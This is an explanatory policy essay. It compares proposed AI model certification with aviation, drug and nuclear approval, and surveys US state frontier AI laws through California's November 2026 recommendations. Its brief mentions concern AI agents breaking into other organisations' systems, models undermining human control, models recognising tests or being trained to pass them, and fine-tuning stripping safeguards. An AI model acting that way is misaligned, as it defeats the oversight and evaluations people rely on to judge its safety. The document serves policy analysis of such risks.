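To get a new airliner design approved in the United States, the manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. The two sides first settle the certification basis, a list of the rules the design must meet, with special conditions for any feature the existing rules don't cover. The manufacturer then proposes how it will prove that the design meets each item, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test, and does the work at its own expense. A system failure that would destroy the aircraft must not result from any single fault and must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance has long put at about one in a billion per hour of flight.

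FAA engineers, or employees of the manufacturer acting with the FAA's authority, check the results. The agency can refuse the certificate. Once it has granted one, the manufacturer must report serious defects, and the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of that type or ground them all. Minor design changes need little more than paperwork, major ones need approval, and a large enough change needs a new certificate.

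Drug approval began after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, that contained a poison used in antifreeze. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the drug, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof that a drug works.

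Today a company may give an experimental drug to people only if the FDA consents or does not object within 30 days. Trials usually run in three phases, from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies for approval for a stated use and must show that the drug is safe when used as labeled and effective in well-controlled trials. FDA scientists review the data, weigh benefit against harm, and approve or refuse the drug. After approval the company must report side effects, and the FDA can demand more studies, change the label or withdraw the drug. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the agency never reviewed.

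A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it starts the main construction of a power reactor. The legal standard is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which Congress left the commission to define. The applicant submits a safety analysis that describes the site and the design and shows how the plant would contain possible accidents, such as a loss of coolant. The commission's staff check the analysis, and the commission can refuse a licence. It has long kept resident inspectors at working plants, and it can order a plant to shut down. An operator may make small changes without asking, but needs an amended licence for changes that could weaken the safety analysis.

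The Humans First signers wrote about nuclear materials, which come under different rules from reactors. A company needs a licence even to possess enriched uranium, partly because thieves might want it. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, might also attract thieves, since anyone who copies them has the model. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring developers to agree to security measures before they begin training.

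Aviation, drug and nuclear regulation all depend on the same features. A standard exists before the examination starts, and the applicant has to prove that the product meets it, so a gap in the evidence counts against the applicant. An examiner sees the evidence itself, and an authority can refuse approval. The authority also keeps its powers after approval, because every examination misses something. In all three industries, control begins long before the first sale. A prototype airliner needs an experimental certificate to fly, and a drug trial and a reactor's construction also need permission.

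### Putting a model through the same steps

Suppose an American developer plans to train a model called Kestrel, larger than anything it has built. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, developers must get authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Kestrel's developer gives the regulator details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how its abilities will grow. During training, the regulator lists the requirements and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. If Kestrel passes, the regulator issues a card with the legal conditions of its use and instructions for keeping it safe.

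Much depends on that list. "Kestrel must be safe" is too vague to be a useful requirement. A better one might be that Kestrel must not give someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. But the regulator would still have to decide how much help is substantial, and whether to compare it with the help available from a search engine or from last year's models.

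One option is to set a threshold in deaths and dollars. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk that an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. This threshold is clear, but it requires evidence of danger before the government can act, whereas the aviation comparison implies that the developer should have to show safety before release. If the results for Kestrel were inconclusive, the developer could release it.

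A numerical standard like aviation's would be very hard to meet by testing. If Kestrel gives dangerous help on a random request with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95 per cent confident that Kestrel fails less than once in a million requests, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure, and for once in a billion, about three billion. This calculation understates the difficulty, because attackers don't choose their requests at random, and someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it.

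Aircraft manufacturers don't fly for three billion hours either. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions during development, and that the absence of crashes in tests is only a small part of the evidence. A manufacturer might show that an accident requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in that hour, the chance of both failing is one in ten billion. This calculation requires knowing what the parts are and how they fail, and nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts with known failure rates.

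What testers can do is look for particular dangers. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that they should test each model twice, without its safeguards to find out what it can do, and with them to find out what it refuses. When they surveyed the leading companies in early 2025, few had published both results. The combinations lead to different decisions:

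| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Use through the developer's own service | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Refuses dangerous requests | Likely safe | Likely safe |
| No dangerous abilities found | Answers dangerous requests | May be safe | May be safe |
| Dangerous abilities found | Refuses dangerous requests | May be safe, with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Dangerous abilities found | Answers dangerous requests | Unsafe until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

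If Kestrel can help make a pathogen but reliably refuses, the regulator could certify it for use through the developer's website and forbid open release. The certificate would still be provisional because, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge, testers can't be sure they have uncovered everything a model can do, and people keep finding new ways around safeguards.

Suppose the regulator also wants proof that Kestrel cannot carry out AI research on its own. METR (2026) examined a similar question about Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its release in June, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 succeeded at some that no public model had managed in METR's tests, and the evaluators could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tasks alone. They concluded, relying also on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier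 research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A month after certification, the developer improves Kestrel. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a specific version, its connected tools and its permitted uses, so the new version would need another review. Aviation regulators can approve small changes with little review because an engineer can usually tell that a new reading light won't affect the wings. The size of a change to a model is a poor guide to its effects. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data, can remove a model's safeguards. A regulator might therefore require a fixed set of tests after every change, and repeat the full examination if the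 results changed or the model's abilities had grown.

Kestrel could also do damage before anyone outside the company used it. In mid-July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model. The company's safety assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal use, but no certifier required either. A certificate required only for release would have come too late to prevent the testing incidents described in California's complaint against OpenAI. The comparison with aircraft and drugs supports a stricter rule, since regulators also control aircraft prototypes and drug trials. That rule would be harder to enforce, because officials can see a product on the market but may never hear of a model running in a company's data centre. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among its five major challenges.

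If the developer published Kestrel's weights, the regulator could no longer undo a mistaken approval. The FAA can ground a fleet and the FDA can withdraw a drug, but no one can recall files that thousands of people have copied. Users could also remove the safeguards, so the examiner would have to judge Kestrel without them. It could still pass if it were too weak to be dangerous even with the safeguards removed.

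### Certifying what nobody can measure

The most serious objection to the comparison is that there is no agreed measure of AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss-of-control risk is at a very early stage, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a company's tests simply because it was trained to do well on them. Cotra thinks current talk of auditing and verification is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

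People who favour certification often reply that regulators can ask for a safety case instead of relying on a single measure. A safety case sets out, claim by claim and with evidence for each, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The regulator sets the goal, and the applicant works out how to show that the system meets it. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

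Anthropic's August 2026 report resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) consists of numbered claims with supporting claims underneath. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The section also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

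Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. A certifier could accept the argument for those models, but it weakens as models become more capable.

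Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the practice. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system goes out of use. AI safety cases have mostly been arguments for releasing a model that already exists. They write that testing a finished product and declaring it safe, without considering the earlier decisions, would not be enough in any other safety-critical industry. A badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that merely approves a conclusion already reached. This favours starting Kestrel's safety case before training.

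The lack of a measure may not be decisive, because drug and aircraft regulators began by enforcing rough standards and improved them over time, often after accidents. Congress introduced drug approval a decade before the first modern randomised trials, and early aircraft rules were crude. But those accidents killed dozens or hundreds of people at a time, and everyone else could learn from them. If the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement are right about the stakes, nobody would survive the worst AI accident to learn from it. Regulators would have to learn from smaller accidents, which companies would have to report.

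### A product with no fixed purpose

An airliner carries passengers and a drug treats a condition, but Kestrel might write poems, review contracts and help run a chemical plant on the same afternoon. No examiner could test every use. Kalkar and colleagues think the need for an independent check depends more on the use than on the model. The same model might need one to screen job applicants but not to draft emails.

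*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that AI developers tell customers how to use a model safely, as suppliers of safety-critical parts do in other industries. A railway supplier, for example, states the conditions under which a component is safe and what the customer must do to keep it safe. AI developers could also include data on how often the model fails. Customers now get the model without the supervision and controls that made it safe in the developer's tests, and have to build a safety argument from scratch.

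That would be useful to a hospital or a railway, which has every reason to follow the instructions, but it would not stop a terrorist. A certificate for Kestrel would therefore need to cover abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands, such as helping with pathogens, while medical or transport regulators dealt with particular uses. Drug regulation has never controlled every use either, since doctors prescribe outside the label. But doctors have professional duties and can lose their licences, and most of Kestrel's users would face neither constraint.

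### Delay and the cost of compliance

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017, and drugs often spend longer than that in human trials. A leading AI developer, by contrast, may release several models in a year, so even a six-month review would mean that customers got models already behind the company's best. Delay would also harm safety if the new model would have helped doctors or found security flaws before criminals did. Meanwhile, foreign developers outside the scheme would keep releasing models.

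Large companies could also bear the expense more easily than small ones. *Certified Safe* names Altman and Amodei among the supporters of approval rules in 2023. Their support may have been sincere, but such rules could also protect the biggest developers from competition.

The common answer is to sort models into tiers by capability and fully examine only the most powerful. *Certified Safe* sets the dividing line by the amount of computation used in training. The developer knows that figure in advance, and few companies can afford enough computation to reach a dangerous level. Computation is a crude guide to danger, however, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the threshold may fail to filter out safe models. Test results would be a better guide, but they are available only after the model exists. A regulator could use computation to decide who must give notice before training, and test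 results to decide how thoroughly to examine the model afterwards.

Tiers would spare a start-up that trains small models, but they wouldn't help a new company compete at the frontier or shorten the review of a model like Kestrel. Someone who supports certification has to accept that delay and argue that the benefits justify it.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the MAX as a modification of a design it first approved in 1967, which let Boeing meet some older certification requirements instead of current ones. Key FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. The agency had also left much of the safety assessment to Boeing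 employees.

*Certified Safe* calls the FAA process "remarkably successful", citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the deaths in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad on foreign airlines, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. The figure is also out of date, since a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.

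The same mistakes could easily happen with Kestrel. The developer might describe a much more capable version as an update and have its own staff run the tests, and the model might gain new tools after the examiners had finished. Still, the FAA could ground the MAX, and it kept the aircraft out of service in the United States until November 2020 while Boeing fixed the software. Without a certifying authority, Boeing and the airlines would have decided whether to stop flying it.

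One proposed remedy is to use examiners whom the developer does not employ. An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets specified criteria. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a design in which a public authority or separate institution would license and supervise these bodies. The examiner would record its plan before testing, and an arbitrator would make binding decisions in disputes about access to information. The examiner could report "insufficient evidence", so a company could not get a better result by withholding data. California created a licence for such bodies in September 2026, though developers do not have to hire them.

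Developers currently set the terms on which evaluators get access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to that of employees, and listed requirements for evaluators, including expertise and owning no shares in the company. The misalignment review was done under an earlier arrangement, in which Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

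METR had much wider access for a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but outsiders could not check the reasoning.

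Companies have legitimate secrets, and regulators in other industries routinely see them. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full findings to the supervising body and publishing a shorter statement on what the examiners checked, the result and its limits. Someone other than the developer and its chosen evaluator could then examine the evidence. Examiners would still be scarce, and the pool overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors, so a licensed body might be formally independent but still share the developer's assumptions about which risks matter.

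A duty of care would give developers a reason to keep looking for dangers that the examiners had missed. If Kestrel caused harm that its developer should have foreseen, a court could hold the company liable even though the model had passed every test. The law would not have to list those tests in advance. But courts generally act after the damage, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Legislators would also have to state that a certificate is no defence. In 2008 the Supreme Court decided that the FDA's approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits over its safety under state law. If AI certificates had the same effect, a weak examination could protect the public less than no examination.

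### Rules that fit a partial likeness

Aviation, drug and nuclear regulation share some features that don't require anyone to measure overall safety. A law could require AI developers to hand over their evidence before release, give independent examiners full access and report incidents. It could also cover internal use and let an authority stop a model's use. The authority could refuse a model that failed a test for one specific danger without declaring that the models that passed were safe. Current tests are probably good enough to support such a law, which would be weaker than certification but go well beyond auditing whether a company followed its own plan.

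The comparison can also support a much stricter rule than most people who use it have asked for. If a company applied to build a reactor but admitted that nobody knew how to assess the risk of a meltdown, the commission would refuse the licence. By the same reasoning, a developer that cannot show its system is safe should not be allowed to build it, which is close to what the signers of the 2025 statement want for superintelligence.

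A ban on the models of mid-2026 would give up a lot for little gain in safety, since both Anthropic and METR thought those models unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That changes once a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do catastrophic harm. The developer would then need positive evidence that its training and safeguards work, and METR's reviewers did not find enough of that evidence in Anthropic's report. A legislator could require full approval for models that reach that point, and testing, incident reports and a power to halt for weaker ones.

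## Which binding rules have US states passed, and what part did campaigns play?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws without that prohibition.

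Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means it helps draft the bill and gathers support for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and the lobbying arm of the Economic Security Project.

### What SB 1047 would have required

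The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, the developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that killed many people or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

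The developer made the judgement, and no official had to approve the release. The Attorney General could seek penalties if the developer judged carelessly and harm followed or was imminent. The penalty was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. A company that had spent $100 million on computing therefore risked up to $10 million for a first violation. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and show the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to a summary of the bill by LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service.

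An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he changed it. The following month he dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He did not make every change Anthropic wanted, and the company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but did not endorse it.

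### Letters to a governor

Both supporters and opponents of the bill wrote letters. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in favour in August. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies followed in early September, and then more than 120 actors, directors and other Hollywood figures. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that rules on frontier safety should come from the federal government. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from founders against the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it.

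Newsom could have learned little about public opinion from the polls. A May poll for the bill's sponsors found 77 per cent of likely voters in favour, while an August poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. The chamber's pollsters had told respondents that the bill would create a new regulatory agency and could expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars.

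In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. CalMatters, a non-profit news service, reported that he argued the bill would curtail innovation. He accepted, however, that the state should act before a catastrophe. The same day, the Governor of California (2024) announced that leading experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on evidence about what frontier models could do.

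The letter from Congress may have mattered more than its eight signatures suggest. Hinton and Bengio's worries and start-up investors' dislike of regulation were already well known. Opposition from California Democrats was less predictable, and it made a veto easier for Governor Newsom to defend. But Newsom also had his own reasons to avoid upsetting the state's largest industry, so he might well have vetoed the bill without their letter.

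### California's second attempt

The expert group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued publicly against SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, offered legislators principles but no draft law. Wiener had already introduced a modest bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. That summer he rewrote it to carry out the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the result "much narrower than its predecessor".

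Encode and the Economic Security Project's California lobbying arm also sponsored SB 53. The third sponsor was the Secure AI Project, a policy group separate from the Alliance for Secure AI. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later.

Besides requiring developers to publish and follow a safety framework, SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the text on the law firm Sidley's website. The Governor of California (2025) listed whistleblower protection among the law's main features, along with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department on how to update it.

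California's SB 53 left out an earlier bill's duty not to release a dangerous model, its outside audits, and its duty to be able to shut a model down. Two months after SB 53 was signed, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for much of what California had dropped. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a federal law should make companies avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and let agencies set formal standards.

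Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 apply to SB 53 too. It covers only the largest models, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties don't depend on where the models are used. The legislature's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), say that smaller companies' models may become dangerous but leave that risk to future legislation. If those two objections had mattered most to the governor, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. The difference was that SB 53 placed a smaller burden on the companies. According to the same findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly required them to continue what they were doing more consistently.

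### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature approved a stricter bill than California's SB 53 in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. This was the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The sponsors dropped yearly outside audits from an early draft before the vote, but the bill still prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

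The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, wrote to legislators that the bill was unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign it. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. In December Hochul proposed to replace most of the text with language from SB 53. Two campaign groups organised a letter in which more than 150 parents asked her to sign the bill unchanged.

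She signed it that month, with an agreement to amend it. The amended act drops the prohibition on release. The fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts, and the main duties now apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, as in California. Bores and Gounardes kept some provisions that SB 53 lacks. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law when it takes effect in January 2027.

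Hochul signed the bill, but the parents did not get the text they had asked for. Their letter may have made it harder for her to veto the bill outright, though her proposal to rewrite it suggests that she already meant to sign some version.

In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, which announced a joint letter to AI companies, Wiener's office wrote that New York "built on SB 53". That is true of the amended act, but the bill New York's legislators first approved drew more on SB 1047. The governor later brought it into line with SB 53.

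### Illinois adds an audit

Representative Daniel Didech first proposed a broader law for Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have made frontier developers and large chatbot providers publish plans for protecting the public and children, and it included outside audits of large frontier developers. A rival proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have freed developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

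The legislature passed neither of these, and instead passed SB 315, a bill from January 2025 whose text the Senate had replaced entirely, according to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker. The new version kept Didech's audits, left out chatbots and child protection, and did not shield developers from liability. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

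Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, was one of the advocates who helped shape the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee in April that the company would prefer federal rules, but saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in developing "aligned frameworks". The bill kept its audit requirement despite opposition from TechNet, an association of technology executives. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, said the audits would oblige private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to go by.

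DLA Piper (2026) found the three states' laws very similar except for these audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, to give SB 315 its formal name, sets out how they will work:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
- The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor reads it on the premises and may restrict note-taking.
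- The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.
- Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

A developer may redact whatever it considers necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, even in the copy of the report that officials request. An Illinois official who suspects that a company has hidden a serious finding may therefore have to go to court to see it. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the whole report.

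Wisor worried that auditors will check a company only against its own framework. He wanted outside evaluators to judge whether models are ready for release. Linero wanted fewer duties and Wisor wanted more, but both pointed to Illinois's lack of its own standard for auditors to apply.

The law also requires large developers to file a statement with the emergency management agency from January 2027, including who owns them, and to share the cost of running the scheme. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Even the $3 million maximum for repeated breaches of the main duties is only 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law treats as large. Publicity, or the prospect of losing a lawsuit after an accident, will probably do more than the fines to make companies comply.

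### Licensed evaluators without compulsory evaluations

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, created a licence for independent verification organisations, though developers don't have to hire one. Applicants must show the state's Government Operations Agency that they have expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

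Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813. As McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would have given developers that passed a check a defence against some lawsuits. A later version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee examined in 2026, would have had a state commission write both minimum and more demanding standards for auditors to use. The law as passed mainly governs who may call themselves a verifier.

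Fathom also paid for public opinion research, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, which found that 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of independent verification organisations and 70 per cent thought them an important first step. Few people can have had a firm opinion about organisations that did not yet exist, so these answers must depend heavily on how the pollsters described them. A Quinnipiac University poll is better evidence because its question included a drawback. It found that 86 per cent favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

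| Law | Main duty | Developers covered | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start | Place on the range from disclosure to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plan, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Outside auditor, Attorney General | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Never | Audit, plus a limit on release |
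| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Disclosure and incident reporting |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | As in SB 53 | Office in the Department of Financial Services, Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Disclosure and incident reporting |
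| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | As in SB 53 | Outside auditor, emergency management agency, Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Filing from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 | Independent audit |
| California SB 813 | Verifiers must earn state recognition | None | Government Operations Agency | None for developers | By 2028 | No duty on developers |
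| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register | None | State registry | None for developers | By 2029 | No duty on developers |

### Did SB 1047 prepare the way, or did the later laws ask for less?

Supporters of SB 1047 can argue that the later laws would not exist without it. Its veto led to the expert group whose report led to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Some of the same people and groups also worked on successive bills. Wiener wrote both California bills, two of the three groups behind SB 1047 sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project worked on SB 53 and then in Illinois.

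All three laws also use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have made developers keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model was available "plus 5 years". Illinois's rule is almost identical, so whoever drafted its audit requirement seems to have started from SB 1047.

There is also strong evidence that the later laws passed because they required less. The California and New York legislatures both approved bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and both governors refused to accept them. Newsom signed SB 53 even though it did not address his stated objections to SB 1047. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after she had an agreement to reduce its requirements to roughly the level of SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 315 two years later. The company may have changed its mind about regulation, but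 SB 315 was also much easier for it to accept.

Asking for less cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the audit requirement passed in Illinois after a similar one had failed in California in 2025. It passed over TechNet's objections, with hardly a vote against it. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, after the legislature had voted, so it cannot explain the result. Earlier scares may have helped. At the signing, Didech mentioned a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public.

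Governors probably signed these bills because they demanded less. Legislators had a text and an experienced coalition ready because of SB 1047. That bill may also have made SB 53 look moderate by comparison, but nobody can know how Newsom would have treated SB 53 if it had come first.

The letters had less effect than the groups behind them. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 AI company employees could not prevent the veto of SB 1047, and the parents could not save the original RAISE Act. Campaigners had more visible success when they drafted bills, testified and tried again the next year. This pattern would fit the idea that letters are mainly useful for bringing a coalition together, but they can't have done much of that here because most of the groups that sponsored these bills were organised before anyone wrote to Newsom or Hochul.

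### California's November 2026 recommendations

In September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous model. Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

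The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor whose research helped develop the idea of independent verification. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for AI companies, and independent bodies would test and verify models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

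Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists more detailed recommendations:

- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, where SB 53 allows 15 days.
- They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and demonstrate that they can shut their models down.
- The state could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence or expertise.
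- Legislators would consider letting officials assign verifiers to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own.
- Contractors and former employees would get the protection that whistleblowers on a company's staff already have.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to work with them again. Assigning the verifiers would deal with this problem.

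In some respects these proposals go well beyond SB 1047, which had no government cap on self-improvement. They would also fill the gap that Linero and Wisor identified in Illinois, since an auditor could measure a company against the state's standard as well as its own plan. On the range of demands in letters and bills, California would move from disclosure and incident reporting to government-set standards. The governor's summary does not propose that officials approve each model before release. A proposed ballot measure that the state's Legislative Analyst's Office examined would come closer to that. Under the measure, a commission would certify frontier AI companies each year and could sometimes delay an expansion of their systems' abilities.

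The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collected praise from several campaigners. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, welcomed the proposal for mandatory evaluators based inside the companies. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session of the legislature because the technology was moving too fast for the normal calendar. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was surprised to find limits on self-improvement as early as page six. He also noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers, the points companies have most reason to lobby on.

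None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts, and Newsom's term ends in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Legislators have already started, and in December PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on a proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

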